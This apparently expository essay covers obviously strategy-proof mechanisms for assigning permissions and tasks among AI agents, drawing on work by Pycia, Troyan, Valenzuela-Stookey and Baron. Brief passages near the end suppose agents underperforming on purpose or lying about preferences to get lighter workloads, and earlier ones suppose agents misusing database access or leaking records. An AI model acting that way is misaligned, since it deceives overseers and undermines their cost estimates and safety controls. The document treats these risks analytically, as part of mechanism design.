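A fixed order favours whoever goes first. Random priority removes this advantage by making every order equally likely. Pycia and Troyan prove that it is the only OSP mechanism that is both Pareto efficient and symmetric, under these conditions:

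- There are as many permissions as agents, and each agent gets exactly one.
- Each agent cares only about its own permission, is never indifferent between two, and might rank them in any order.
- There are no payments.
- Pareto efficiency holds for every combination of preferences and every random draw.
- Symmetry means that if two agents exchange preferences, they exchange their chances as well, and nothing else changes.

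Random priority is the "only" procedure in the sense that any other procedure meeting the conditions gives every possible assignment the same probability as random priority does when agents play honestly, even if agents are asked different questions. If there are more agents than permissions, random priority is still OSP, but the theorem no longer rules out procedures with different results.

Symmetry requires more than giving equal chances to agents with identical preferences. Pycia and Troyan had already constructed other rules that meet this weaker requirement and are Pareto efficient and even strongly OSP.

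The proof starts from any Pareto-efficient OSP procedure without random moves and places the agents in its roles at random. For any given set of preferences, it pairs each way of filling the roles with a serial dictatorship order that leads to the same assignment, using each order exactly once. Drawing roles at random therefore gives each assignment the same probability as drawing an order at random.

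A principal that cannot tell its agents apart in advance therefore has little to gain from a more elaborate rule than random priority. Suppose it considers each combination of preferences equally likely no matter which agent holds which preferences. Then every Pareto-efficient OSP mechanism, symmetric or not, gives the same expected share of agents their first choice. The same is true of the share who get one of their top two choices, and of any other statistic that ignores which agent is which. Requiring strong OSP instead of OSP doesn't worsen these expected results, since random priority satisfies both.

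*An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) supports random priority on grounds other than OSP. It derives the rule from efficiency, symmetry and a third condition, which roughly requires an assignment to become more likely as it rises in the agents' rankings. A principal that has to collect all the rankings at once, and so cannot have OSP, therefore still has a reason to use random priority.

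Even before anyone chooses, random priority can give agents worse prospects than another lottery would. In the example, it gives each agent a one-in-three chance of each permission, which is worth about 6.3 to A and 4 to B. Another lottery could give B an even chance of the browser or the database and no chance of the GPU quota. A would then get the GPU quota with probability two thirds and each of the others with probability one sixth, while C's chances stayed the same. This lottery is worth about 7.7 to A and 5 to B, so both would prefer it. But Pycia and Troyan cite a 1990 result by Lin Zhou that, with three or more agents, no strategy-proof mechanism that treats equals equally can always make such improvements.

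### Taking a permission or passing

Serial dictatorship belongs to a wider class that Pycia and Troyan call millipede games. On its turn, an agent can take one of the permissions on offer and leave. Sometimes it can instead pass and wait for a better offer. When there are no payments and agents may rank their possible results in any order, every OSP mechanism is equivalent to a millipede game.

An agent can have only one way of passing at each turn. Suppose it had two, and each might lead to either the browser or the database. Neither would be obviously better for an agent that wanted the browser, because it might choose one and get the database when the other might have led to the browser.

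Giving an agent a single option to pass works if the agent cannot regret passing. If a permission it was waiting for becomes unavailable, the next offer it receives must include everything it has turned down so far.

Pycia and Troyan give an example with abstract objects that can be adapted to three agents dividing access to a browser, a GPU quota and a database. Agent D moves first and may take the browser, take the GPU quota or pass. If D takes one, agent E chooses between the remaining two permissions and agent F gets the last. If D passes, it must want the database most, and E may then take the GPU quota or pass. If E takes the quota, D gets the database and F gets the browser. If E passes, F may take any of the three. If F takes the browser or the GPU quota, D gets the database and E gets the remaining permission. If F takes the database, D chooses between the browser and the GPU quota,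 and E gets the other.

If D wants the database most, the worst result of passing is that F takes it and D has to choose between the browser and the GPU quota. D had the same choice at the start, so passing is obviously best. But D has to rely on choosing sensibly at its second turn, so this game requires more foresight than serial dictatorship.

*Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) compares games of this kind with auctions. In a clock auction, the price gets steadily worse for a bidder that stays in, whereas in these games the offers improve over time for an agent that passes.

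Bade and Gonczarowski identify exactly which of these games are Pareto efficient when each agent receives one item. In their procedure, sequential barter with lurkers, the principal gradually gives agents claims on items. At most two ordinary claimants are active at a time, and each may take an item it has a claim on, or the two may swap. There may also be any number of lurkers, which are agents that have turned down every item they could get except one, as D has after passing. Since D must want the database most, the principal can rule out giving it to E without losing efficiency, and this makes room for F as another claimant.

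Such rules are easy to overlook. According to Bade and Gonczarowski, the first version of Pycia and Troyan's paper claimed that barter without lurkers covered every efficient case, and later versions corrected this. Bade and Gonczarowski also doubt that the word "obvious" fits, because the argument for honesty can involve a lot of bookkeeping and may change substantially from one point in the game to another.

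This objection is weaker if a program does the bookkeeping and the agent only has to know what it is guaranteed after passing. The more complex games still offer little benefit when all agents have equal standing, because assigning the roles at random produces the same chances as random priority. They are more useful when some agents have a prior claim.

### When some agents have a prior claim

The principal may want to put the agent that maintains a database first in line for database access. This works with two claimants. Suppose A is first in line for the browser and the GPU quota, and B for the database and a payment tool. The principal asks A whether its favourite of the four is one of its own two. If A says yes, it takes that permission and B chooses from the rest. If A says no, the principal asks B the same question about B's two permissions. If B says yes, it takes its favourite and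 A chooses from the rest. If B also says no, each agent's favourite is one of the other's permissions, so they swap. Either agent can safely give an honest no, because it can still have either of its own permissions if it doesn't get its favourite.

Top trading cycles extends this idea to more agents. Each agent points to its favourite available permission, and each permission points to the agent that is first in line for it. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the agents in it receive the permissions they point to and leave, and the remaining agents repeat the process. The rule is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

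Trading may not be OSP with three claimants. Suppose A is first in line for the browser, B for the GPU quota and C for the database, and the principal already knows that each likes its own permission least. A likes the GPU quota best and the database second. If A reports this truthfully, B and C may trade with each other and leave A with the browser. If A claims to like the database best, it may get the database by trading with C. A's best result from lying, the database, is therefore better than its worst result from honesty, the browser.

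Changing the order of the questions does not help, because some agent must be the first to reveal which of the others' permissions it prefers, and all three are in the same position as A. It also would not help if the principal knew less about their preferences. Li proved that top trading cycles is not OSP in this original form, where each agent starts out owning one item.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles* (Troyan, 2019) gives the exact condition on priorities under which top trading cycles can be made OSP. Bade and Gonczarowski describe the condition as items never pointing to more than two agents at once. Troyan considers this unlikely in most applications and suggests that this may explain why organisers rarely use the rule. Mandal and Roy (2020), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Assignment Rules*, point out that Troyan assumes equal numbers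 of agents and objects. They characterise a wider class of efficient OSP rules under which no agent can change what others get without changing what it gets itself.

Top trading cycles makes sense only if the principal has a reason for who starts with which permission. If the principal assigns the initial permissions at random and then lets agents trade by this rule, each possible final assignment has the same probability as under random priority, so the principal might as well let the agents choose in random order.

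In deferred acceptance, the basis of the medical match, each permission has a priority list of agents. Each agent applies for its favourite, and each permission goes provisionally to the applicant highest on its list. Rejected agents apply for their next choice and may displace a provisional holder. The result is stable, meaning that no agent would rather have a permission that went to someone with lower priority for it.

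The version in which agents apply is the only strategy-proof rule that always gives a stable result, so no other stable rule could be OSP. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that it can be made OSP in some cases. If all the lists are identical, the agents can choose in that order. More generally, it can be made OSP if the lists are acyclic, meaning that no list puts A above B and B above C while another puts C above A. With acyclic lists, at most two different agents are at the top of the lists at any stage, so the principal can use the same questions as with two claimants.

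With three or more agents and permissions, there are always some priority lists for which no stable rule is OSP. For example:

| Permission | Highest priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A | B | C |
| GPU quota | B | C | A |
| Database | C | A | B |

Suppose A likes the GPU quota best and the browser second. If A applies honestly and C also wants the GPU quota, C gets it because it has priority, and A gets the browser. Now suppose A pretends to like the database best and the GPU quota second, while B and C both apply for the browser. C loses to B, applies for the database and displaces A, which then gets the GPU quota. So, depending on what B and C apply for, A may get its second choice by being honest and its first choice by lying.

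Ashlagi and Gonczarowski also show that in a large market with random priorities, very likely no stable rule is OSP for more than two agents. They infer that better explanations may not prevent the mistakes people make under deferred acceptance, so organisers need to earn participants' trust. They also found a cyclic example with three agents in which deferred acceptance is still OSP, so acyclic lists are not necessary. Thomas (2020) later determined exactly which priorities make deferred acceptance OSP, in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*.

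If a principal sets its own priorities, the safest course is to rank all the agents once and use that ranking for every permission, at most swapping neighbouring pairs from one permission to another.

### Safety must come before the choice

OSP concerns only an agent's incentive to choose honestly. If an agent wants database access to do damage, it will honestly choose the database when its turn comes, and serial dictatorship will give it access. The principal therefore has to build every safety requirement into the menu before the agent chooses.

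Vetoing an agent's choice afterward would undo its incentive to be honest. Suppose A values a payment tool at 10 and the browser at 9. The principal lets A choose, but refuses requests for the payment tool half the time and gives A something worthless to it instead. Asking for the payment tool is then worth 5 on average, while asking for the browser is worth 9 for certain, so A does better to hide its real preference. If the principal leaves the payment tool off the menu from the start, A picks the browser. Withdrawing a permission after misuse weakens the incentive less, because the agent can avoid it by behaving well, although false alarms restore some of the uncertainty.

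The menu also has to account for combinations of permissions. An agent that can read customer records and send email outside the company can leak the records, even if each permission is harmless by itself. If agents can message each other, splitting the two permissions between agents A and B creates the same risk. Once A has chosen access to the records, the principal must take outside email off B's menu, just as it removes options that would exceed a risk cap.

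These restrictions can prevent swaps that both agents want. If the principal bars A from the GPU quota and B from the browser, A may end up with the browser and B with the GPU quota, even though each would prefer the other's permission. If the restrictions are there for safety, the principal does not want the swap, but if they are left over from an old configuration, they make both agents worse off for no benefit. Separate restrictions for each agent also make the mechanism asymmetric, so the argument that random priority is the only suitable rule no longer applies. An agent late in the order may be barred from every remaining permission. It then gets nothing unless the principal set aside a safe permission for it before the first agent chose.

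## Dividing tasks when each agent may keep a default workload

When agents trade tasks, an agent that likes two trades and asks for one may lose the chance to make the other, as with the three claimants in top trading cycles. Valenzuela-Stookey solves this problem by having the principal offer each agent a menu of trades in which at most one can benefit the agent, whatever its preferences are.

### Known performance and private burdens

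Like the hospital with its doctors, the principal knows how well each agent does each type of task but not how burdensome the agent finds it. It measures performance as a loss per task, such as the expected damage from mistakes. There is a fixed number of tasks of each type, and all of them must be done. There are no payments. Each agent may insist on keeping its default workload, a bundle of tasks that could come from its current contract or from the principal's idea of a fair share. The defaults together cover all the tasks, so the principal can always fall back on them.

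Write $\pi_j(i)$ for agent $j$'s performance cost on a task of type $i$, $c_j(i)$ for its private cost, which is always positive, and $x_j(i)$ for the number of such tasks it gets. The principal wants to minimise

$$\sum_j \sum_i \pi_j(i)\, x_j(i),$$

while each agent wants to minimise its own workload, $\sum_i c_j(i)\, x_j(i)$. The number of tasks can be an average over a lottery, so 2.5 tasks may mean an even chance of two or three.

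The principal cares about the agents' workloads only because an agent whose workload would rise can insist on keeping its default.

Suppose agents A and B each have a default of 10 code reviews and 10 log checks. A's performance cost is 1 per review and 3 per log check, while B's is 3 per review and 1 per log check. The principal would like A to do more of the reviews and B more of the log checks:

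| Assignment | A's tasks | B's tasks | Total performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 reviews, 10 log checks | 10 reviews, 10 log checks | 80 |
| Swap 5 for 5 | 15 reviews, 5 log checks | 5 reviews, 15 log checks | 60 |
| Swap 10 for 10 | 20 reviews | 20 log checks | 40 |

Whether A accepts depends on how much of a burden each task is to it, which only A knows. If a review is a burden of 2 and a log check a burden of 3, the five-for-five swap cuts A's total burden from 50 to 45. If the burdens are reversed, the swap raises the total from 50 to 55, and A will insist on its default.

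The principal can ask both agents whether they want the swap and carry it out only if both say yes. This procedure is OSP. If the swap would help A, the worst result of saying yes is that B refuses and A keeps its default, which it would also get by saying no. If the swap would hurt A, saying no guarantees it the default, and saying yes can't give it anything better.

### When asking helps the principal

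A principal that must respect the defaults can't reassign any tasks without asking the agents first. Suppose private costs can be anywhere from 1 to 5 per task. If the principal orders the five-for-five swap, A might have a cost of 5 per review and 1 per log check, in which case its workload rises by 20. Any other fixed reassignment can also leave an agent worse off than under its default. Suppose each agent has a cost of 5 for every task it gains and 1 for every task it loses. Every task that one agent loses goes to another, so the total workload rises and at least one agent is worse off.

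Now suppose the principal asks both agents whether they would accept a ten-for-ten swap, and each agent is equally likely to prefer either type of task, independently of the other. The probability that both accept is one quarter, so the expected performance cost falls from 80 to 70. Giving orders would reduce it to 40, so asking recovers a quarter of the performance lost because of the agents' rights. Asking would recover more with more agents. With 100 agents like A and 100 like B, about half of each group would want to swap, and the average performance cost per pair would be about 60.

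Valenzuela-Stookey's first theorem gives general conditions for such gains. It assumes that every agent's default includes some tasks of every type and that all agents' private costs come from the same bounded range, though high costs may be more likely for one agent than for another. Under these assumptions, letting agents choose can give the principal a better result than the defaults if and only if private costs are uncertain and at least two agents differ in performance. If private costs were certain, the principal would have nothing to learn from the agents, and if all agents performed equally well, reassigning tasks would gain nothing.

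Under the same conditions, whenever the principal can gain from a mechanism that meets only the weaker Bayesian standard, it can also gain from an OSP mechanism, though possibly less. The Bayesian standard requires only that honesty be best on average.

The proof needs only trades between two agents. The trade must lower the performance cost, and each agent must gain from it under some possible private costs. Each of these three conditions puts the trade on one side of a plane through the origin. If private costs vary, some trade meets all three conditions for some pair of types. The principal can then scale that trade down until neither agent gives up more tasks than it has.

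This works even if A is better at both types of task. Suppose A's performance cost is 1 per task and B's is 3. Swapping one review for one log check gains the principal nothing, but it can offer A three more reviews in return for two fewer log checks. If A's private costs are 1 per review and 3 per log check, its total private cost falls by 3. B gives up three reviews and takes on two log checks, so if its private cost is 2 for either, its total falls by 2. B now does one task fewer and A one more, which lowers the principal's total performance cost by 2.

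The principal has more options if it may exceed the defaults slightly. If workloads may rise by up to 10 percent, it can order A and B to swap one review for one log check without asking them. Even for an agent with private costs of 5 and 1, the workload rises only from 60 to 64. Letting the agents choose still improves on the defaults, but ordering a fixed swap may do better. If the defaults are strict and the private costs of every type of task are uncertain, the best mechanism always gives the agents a choice.

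### Why a menu should not contain two attractive trades

In the swap between A and B, each agent can only say yes or no. Valenzuela-Stookey studies a wider class, trading mechanisms, in which each agent gets a menu and each option on the menu is a set of bundles. One option contains only the default. All agents choose at the same time. The principal then uses a selection rule it announced in advance to pick an assignment in which every agent's bundle belongs to the set that agent chose.

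Since each agent moves only once, the OSP test is short. Write $k$ for the option that agent $j$ chooses, $k'$ for any other option on its menu, $k_{-j}$ for the other agents' choices, and $P_j$ for the bundle that the selection rule gives agent $j$. Choosing $k$ is obviously dominant for an agent with private costs $c_j$ if

$$\sup_{k_{-j}} \; c_j \cdot P_j(k, k_{-j}) \;\leq\; \inf_{k_{-j}} \; c_j \cdot P_j(k', k_{-j})$$

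for every $k'$. The heaviest workload that can follow from choosing $k$ must be no heavier than the lightest that can follow from choosing anything else.

Add test runs as a third type of task, and suppose an agent's private costs are 3 per review, 1 per log check and 2 per test run. The principal offers it two trades:

- $(-1, +1, 0)$, which replaces reviews with log checks one for one and lightens the workload by 2 each time.
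- $(-1, 0, +1)$, which replaces reviews with test runs one for one and lightens the workload by 1 each time.

The agent prefers to take log checks, but if no other agent wants to give up log checks for reviews, it keeps its default workload. If it had asked for test runs, it might have gained 1 per swap. The worst result of choosing the better trade is therefore worse than the best result of choosing the other, so the menu is not OSP. To choose well, the agent would have to guess which trade the principal is more likely to carry out.

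Letting agents choose an amount causes the same difficulty. Suppose A gains from every swap and can ask for either "ten swaps or none" or "five swaps or none". Ten would be better, but five may be easier to arrange. The principal therefore lets agents choose only a direction of trade, such as exchanging log checks for reviews one for one, and decides how many swaps to make. The possible results lie on a ray, a line that starts at the default and runs in that direction.

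Any two rays on the same menu must also be polarized. Write $\kappa'$ and $\kappa''$ for their directions. They are polarized if there are weights $y', y'' \geq 0$, not both zero, such that

$$y'\kappa' + y''\kappa'' \geq 0$$

for every type of task. An agent that made both trades in these proportions would have at least as many tasks of every type as before. Since that can't lighten its workload, the two trades can't both benefit it.

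The trades $(-1, +1, 0)$ and $(+2, -1, 0)$ pass this test, because together they add one review and change nothing else. At most one of them can help:

| Private costs (review, log check, test run) | Change in workload from $(-1, +1, 0)$ | Change in workload from $(+2, -1, 0)$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | −2 | +5 | The first trade |
| (1, 3, 2) | +2 | −1 | The second trade |
| (2, 3, 2) | +1 | +1 | The default |

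Two trades that remove the same type of task always fail, since no combination of them can restore the number of those tasks. Trades that remove different types can fail too. For example, $(-1, +1, 0)$ and $(+1, -2, 0)$ together leave the agent with one fewer log check, and an agent with private costs of 3 per review and 2 per log check gains 1 from either trade.

### Why polarized rays are enough

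The first part of Valenzuela-Stookey's second theorem is that every polarized ray mechanism is OSP. If one ray on the menu benefits the agent, every bundle on that ray is at least as good as the agent's default, and no bundle on any other ray is better than the default. If no ray benefits the agent, it can safely keep its default.

The second part covers all other OSP trading mechanisms and assumes that any combination of positive private costs is possible. Each of these mechanisms has a corresponding polarized ray mechanism with the same defaults, in which agents make the same choices and each option contains every bundle the principal could have selected in the original. In Valenzuela-Stookey's terms, the polarized ray mechanism effectively dominates the original, so the principal loses nothing by switching to it and may have more bundles to choose from.

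The proof narrows down step by step what an OSP menu can contain:

1. Every option must contain the default. If all the other agents keep their defaults, the tasks left over are exactly this agent's default, and somebody must do them.
2. An agent's honest choice may therefore leave it with its default. So no option that it turns down may contain anything it likes better than its default.
3. No option can contain one bundle that an agent likes better than its default and another that the same agent likes less. By step 2 the agent would have to choose this option, but then it might end up worse off than if it had kept its default.
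4. If an option contained bundles in two different directions from the default, some private costs would usually make one better than the default and the other worse. So the bundles must lie on a single ray, unless they all only add tasks or all only remove them.
5. By step 2 again, no agent may benefit from two different rays. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, shows that this is the same as requiring the rays to be polarized.

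The principal can drop any option that only adds tasks, because no agent would choose it. Every agent would choose an option that only removes tasks, and such an option can't appear alongside a useful ray. An agent offered one can therefore choose only between its default and "the default or less". Valenzuela-Stookey includes this menu in the class. It suits an agent that performs so badly that the principal only wants to take work away from it.

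The theorem covers only mechanisms in which all agents choose once, at the same time. *Strategic Simplicity in Multidimensional Screening* (Valenzuela-Stookey, Baron and Lombardo, 2026) extends the analysis to step-by-step games, where OSP mechanisms keep much of the same structure. If the principal requires strong OSP, which suits agents that cannot plan later moves, the mechanisms essentially reduce to offering polarized menus one after another. The paper describes the options as narrow veto rights, since an agent that picks a ray rules out every bundle not on it.

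### Small menus and a free hand for the principal

With $I$ types of task, a polarized menu has at most $I + 1$ options. Every useful ray must remove some type of task, and no two rays may remove the same type, so there are at most $I$ rays plus the default. With three types, for instance, the principal could let an agent give up one task of any type in return for one of each of the other two. These three rays and the default make a menu of four options.

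Short menus are easy to describe, but they limit what agents can express. Only one trade may take reviews away, so the principal must decide in advance what an agent that gives up reviews will do instead. If the principal picks log checks and the agent would have accepted only test runs, no trade takes place.

The principal has much more freedom after the agents have chosen, because any selection rule that respects their choices keeps the mechanism OSP. Suppose A has chosen to replace log checks with reviews, while B and a third agent, C, have chosen the reverse. B's performance costs are still 3 per review and 1 per log check, and C's are 2 and 1. Each swap between A and B saves the principal 4, and each swap between A and C saves 3. The principal can make all ten swaps with B and leave C at its default. C was still right to choose as it did, because no other option on its menu could have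 given it a better result.

The agents don't need to know the selection rule or each other's menus. Each agent can check from its own assignment that the principal kept to the ray the agent chose, so the principal can make this promise to each agent separately. The principal can wait for the agents' choices and then compute whichever assignment respects them and has the best expected performance. The defaults are always permitted, so expected performance can't be worse than under the defaults, even if the principal has misjudged how likely the agents are to want each trade.

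Choosing the best menus is harder because how far one agent can trade depends on what the others choose. Valenzuela-Stookey simplifies the problem by requiring only that the assignments add up to the right number of tasks on average. The principal can then set an internal price for each type of task, design each agent's menu separately at those prices, and adjust the prices until the average totals are correct. The result is close to the best polarized ray mechanism when there are many agents of each kind. Designing even one agent's menu is still computationally difficult, and Valenzuela-Stookey leaves open whether it can be done efficiently.

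### Child-protection investigators

The problem is much easier with only two types of task. Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) solve it in *Reforming Rotations* and apply the solution to child-protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether a child should go into foster care. New cases go to the investigator at the top of a queue, who then moves to the back. In the long run, this rotation gives all investigators the same mix of cases, whatever they are good at or find hard.

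The mechanism sorts cases into high-risk and low-risk and gives each investigator two personal exchange rates. For example, an investigator might be able to give up 1.5 low-risk cases for each extra high-risk case, or take on 3 low-risk cases for each high-risk case given up. An investigator who finds a high-risk case as burdensome as 1.2 low-risk ones gains from taking more high-risk cases. One who finds it as burdensome as 4 low-risk cases gains from giving up high-risk cases, and one who finds it as burdensome as 2 keeps the default. The menu of trades is polarized if the first rate is no higher than the second.

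Separate rates let the principal use what it knows about performance. If an investigator is good at high-risk cases, the principal can raise the second rate to make giving them up less attractive, without changing the terms for taking more. Under some regularity conditions on preferences, and with many agents, a mechanism with two rates per agent does as well for the principal as any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism, so requiring OSP does not make the principal worse off.

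Baron and colleagues simulated the mechanism using a survey of investigators' preferences and records of investigations from 2008 to 2016. In their baseline simulation, unnecessary foster placements fell by 14 percent and investigators missed fewer cases of maltreatment. No investigator was worse off, and 26 percent were better off by at least 10 percent. Baron and colleagues also simulated an assignment that held each investigator's number of cases fixed and was otherwise based only on performance. Children had better outcomes under this assignment, but 27 percent of investigators were worse off by at least 10 percent.

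Cases arrive one at a time, so the principal can't assign them all at once. Investigators choose a direction at the start, and the principal uses their choices to set each investigator's target for each type of case. It then gives each new case to the investigator who has received the smallest share of their target for that type. If A has received 6 of its target of 15 reviews and B has received 1 of its target of 5, the next review goes to B, because B is at 20 percent and A is at 40 percent. This version is only approximately strategy-proof, because the principal has to forecast how many cases will arrive, but the approximation improves over longer periods. A principal with a steady stream of work for AI agents could use the same rule.

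### Why ask an AI agent at all

These papers are about people. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, the firm already knows how much computation the machines need for each task, so the machines have no private information to report.

The same paper gives several reasons for a firm to respect its workers' preferences. Overworked people burn out or leave, other firms compete for them, and some contracts guarantee that a new system will not make them worse off. A company that runs AI agents on its own servers has none of these reasons. Its agents can't resign. If one type of task takes more computation, the company can measure the difference. If a model does worse at work it dislikes, this shows up in its performance cost. The company should therefore order the ten-for-ten swap and get a total cost of 40, since asking the agents first could only put the saving at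 risk.

By contrast, agents with different owners may cooperate without access to each other's internal state, as they do under Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The other agent can also refuse a task, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, which documents how its software tracks tasks, includes a "rejected" state for such refusals.

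A right to refuse differs from a default workload. If an agent that refuses gets no tasks, its default is zero, and an agent that finds every task a burden will never accept one unless the principal pays it.

Polarized menus fit better if the owners have already committed to some work. Suppose two vendors have each agreed to do 10 reviews and 10 log checks a month for a fixed fee. Each knows its own computing and staff costs, and each can hold the principal to the contract. The principal can then offer both vendors a menu of trades and lower its performance cost without renegotiating the fees.

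A company could also promise its own agents a default workload, for example in case their preferences matter morally. In the example with A and B, if each agent is equally likely to prefer either type of task, the promise raises the company's expected total cost from 40 to 70. The promise also has to last, because an agent that expects the company to use today's answer to set a worse default next month has a reason to hide what it prefers.

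Tomašev and colleagues consider a more distant possibility, in which people contract with fully autonomous agents that pursue their own sub-goals without explicit checks and permissions. A principal might have to negotiate with such agents even if it owned them.

Asking agents for their preferences may achieve little if they are copies of one model. Copies with the same tools perform equally well, so the principal has no reason to move tasks between them. Copies with different tools may perform differently but still have the same preferences. If both prefer reviews to log checks, B will refuse every swap that A wants. Valenzuela-Stookey assumes that agents' preferences are independent, which is more plausible for two doctors than for two copies of the same model.

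### Burdens, sums and performance estimates

The mechanism also works only if every task is a burden. A vendor paid per task may want more tasks, and so may a model rewarded in training for completing them. Suppose an agent gains 2 from each review and 3 from each log check. It benefits from $(-1, +1, 0)$, which replaces a review with a log check, and also from $(+2, -1, 0)$, which replaces a log check with two reviews. A menu that is OSP for agents that dislike work is therefore not OSP for agents that want it.

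If the principal knows that agents want more of everything, as they probably do with permissions such as hours of database access, it can reverse the test. Two trades are then safe to offer together if some combination of them adds nothing of any type. But the principal has to know whether agents want more of everything or less of everything, and an agent that likes some tasks and dislikes others may fit neither version of the test.

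An agent's private burdens must also add up task by task, so that the tenth review is as burdensome as the first. Suppose each review has a burden of 2 up to the fifteenth and 6 after that, because the material no longer fits in the agent's context window, while each log check has a burden of 3. The agent's default workload of ten reviews and ten log checks has a total burden of 50. Swapping five log checks for reviews reduces the total to 45, but swapping ten raises it to 60. The agent can no longer safely choose this ray, because it doesn't know how many swaps the principal will make.

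The principal could fix this by promising to make no more than five swaps, if it knew where the costs jump. It could also start every task in a fresh context, which should bring an agent's costs closer to additive. Baron and colleagues defend the assumption for investigators in a similar way, because investigators handle their cases over time and the default keeps their total workload from rising. They also point out that the principal can fall back on the defaults whatever form the agents' preferences take, so it never has to accept a higher performance cost than it started with.

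This protection depends on how accurately the principal estimates performance. If the principal has mixed up A's and B's performance costs, the ten-for-ten swap raises the true total from 80 to 120. The agents won't warn the principal, because each considered only its own burden when agreeing to the swap.

Performance is hard to estimate in child protection because once a child goes into foster care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. Baron and colleagues can still compare investigators because the rotation assigns cases roughly at random. The principal can often give two AI agents the same review and compare the results. But an outside vendor may replace its model without notice, and then the old estimates no longer apply.

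Agents may also perform badly on purpose to get a lighter workload. Baron and colleagues show that their mechanism limits this. Under somewhat stronger conditions on preferences, almost any agent that has answered honestly and specialised in one type of task gets better terms if it performs slightly better on that type, so it can't gain by performing slightly worse.

The result doesn't cover an agent that both lies about its preferences and works badly, or large drops in performance. An agent that is bad enough at both types of task may receive no tasks, which is the lightest workload possible. An investigator who tried this would risk being fired, and a vendor would risk losing its contract, but a model inside a company's own system might face no comparable risk.

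## Dividing tasks with payments, and what is lost

A principal has to pay agents that can refuse every task. With a single task to assign, an OSP auction is easy to build.

### A falling price for one task

Suppose a task would cost 4 for agent A, 7 for agent B and 9 for agent C, and each agent knows only its own cost. The principal offers 12 for the task, then lowers the offer by 1 at a time. At each offer it asks the remaining agents, in the order A, B, C, whether they would still do the task for that amount. An agent that says no leaves for good. When only one agent remains, it does the task for the last amount it agreed to.

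C leaves at 8. At 6, A agrees and B leaves, so A does the task for 6 and gains 2.

The argument for honesty mirrors the one for the rising clock. When the offer is 8, A gets 0 by leaving, and the worst it can get by staying until the offer drops below 4 is also 0. When the offer is 6 for B or 8 for C, staying can't earn them more than the 0 they get by leaving. It is therefore obviously dominant for each agent to stay exactly as long as the offer covers its cost.

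The principal pays A 6 for a task that costs A 4, because it stops lowering the offer when B leaves. It could start at 5 and save 1, but then nobody would have done the task if A's cost had been 6.

### Why several different tasks are harder

The principal could run a separate clock for each task, but the clocks together are not OSP. Bade and Gonczarowski give the example of a bidder in two rising-price auctions, first for a bottle of wine and then for a violin. The bidder values the wine at 4, and the price has reached 3. If the bidder leaves the wine auction now and nobody else wants the violin, it gets the violin for free. If it stays, rivals may outbid it for both. The best result of leaving is therefore better than the worst result of staying.

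Leaving the wine auction doesn't help the bidder win the violin, because the violin's other bidders know nothing about the wine auction. But seeing this takes contingent reasoning, because the bidder has to hold the violin auction fixed while it compares its choices in the wine auction. The test is arguably too strict here, since a bidder that treated the two auctions as separate would make no mistake.

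A cleverer format doesn't help. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with two or more goods, no OSP mechanism can always give each good to whoever values it most and charge losers nothing. This is true even if values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two bidders and two goods, and suppose each bidder values the goods at (20, 2), (8, 8) or (6, 6). A mechanism that is OSP for all additive values must also be OSP when only these three types can occur.
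2. Some bidder must be the first to face a question with more than one possible answer. It has only three possible types, so at least one answer comes from a single type.
3. A bidder of that type gains almost nothing from honesty if its rival has the same type, because the competition pushes prices up to its own values.
4. With a different answer and a different rival, it could have gained more.

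If each good sells at the second-highest value, the gains are:

| True type | Worst gain from honesty | Lie | Rival's type | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 2) | 0 | (8, 8) | (6, 6) | 10, from both goods for 12 |
| (8, 8) | 0 | (6, 6) | (20, 2) | 6, from the second good for 2 |
| (6, 6) | 0 | (8, 8) | (20, 2) | 4, from the second good for 2 |

Other payment rules change these numbers only slightly. Under any strategy-proof rule that charges losers nothing, an agent's worst-case gain from honesty is at most 2, while its best-case gains from the three lies are at least 8, 5 and 3.

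Bade and Gonczarowski's theorem is about goods, but it also holds for tasks if costs are additive. Suppose the principal could do any task itself at a cost of 25. An agent with a cost of 5 that receives 17 for a task gains 12, as does a bidder who values a good at 20 and pays 8 for it. Subtracting costs and payments from 25 turns any task auction into an auction of goods. So if agents without a task receive nothing, no OSP mechanism can always give each of several tasks to the agent with the lowest cost. Polarized ray mechanisms remain OSP because they do not aim for the lowest total cost.

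### How large the loss can be

An approximation ratio measures how far a mechanism's assignment falls short of the best possible one in the worst case. A ratio of 2 means the mechanism always achieves at least half the maximum or, if the aim is to minimise something, at most twice the minimum.

*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) studies auctions of several items to bidders with additive values. If no bidder can lose by taking part and the auctioneer never pays bidders, no deterministic OSP mechanism can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total value, where k is the number of items or the number of bidders, whichever is smaller. Selling everything as one bundle in a clock auction gives the same guarantee. Suppose three bidders each value a different item at 10 and the other two items at 0. Selling the items separately could produce a total value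 of 30, but the bundle is worth only 10 to whoever wins it. For tasks, the corresponding loss is in what the principal saves by not doing the work itself.

Ron also finds an exception that a principal could use. If every bidder values each item at zero, a fixed low amount or a fixed high amount, the auctioneer can price every item at the low amount. Bidders first take the items they value at the high amount, then take any others they want in a second round. This procedure is OSP and maximizes total value. If each task costs an agent either 3 or 7, the principal would offer 7 per task and let agents first take the tasks that cost them 3.

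### Finishing all the jobs early

A principal in a hurry may care more about when the last job is done than about total cost. If the agents work in parallel, that finishing time is the makespan, the longest total processing time of any agent. In the scheduling literature, an agent's cost is the time it spends working, and its gain is its payment minus that time.

Suppose all jobs are alike and each agent has one private number, the time it needs per job. Strategy-proof mechanisms can then achieve the minimum makespan if computing time is not a constraint, as Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) note in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. OSP mechanisms often can't, and Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2018) give a short proof for two agents and two jobs in *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms*, using these numbers.

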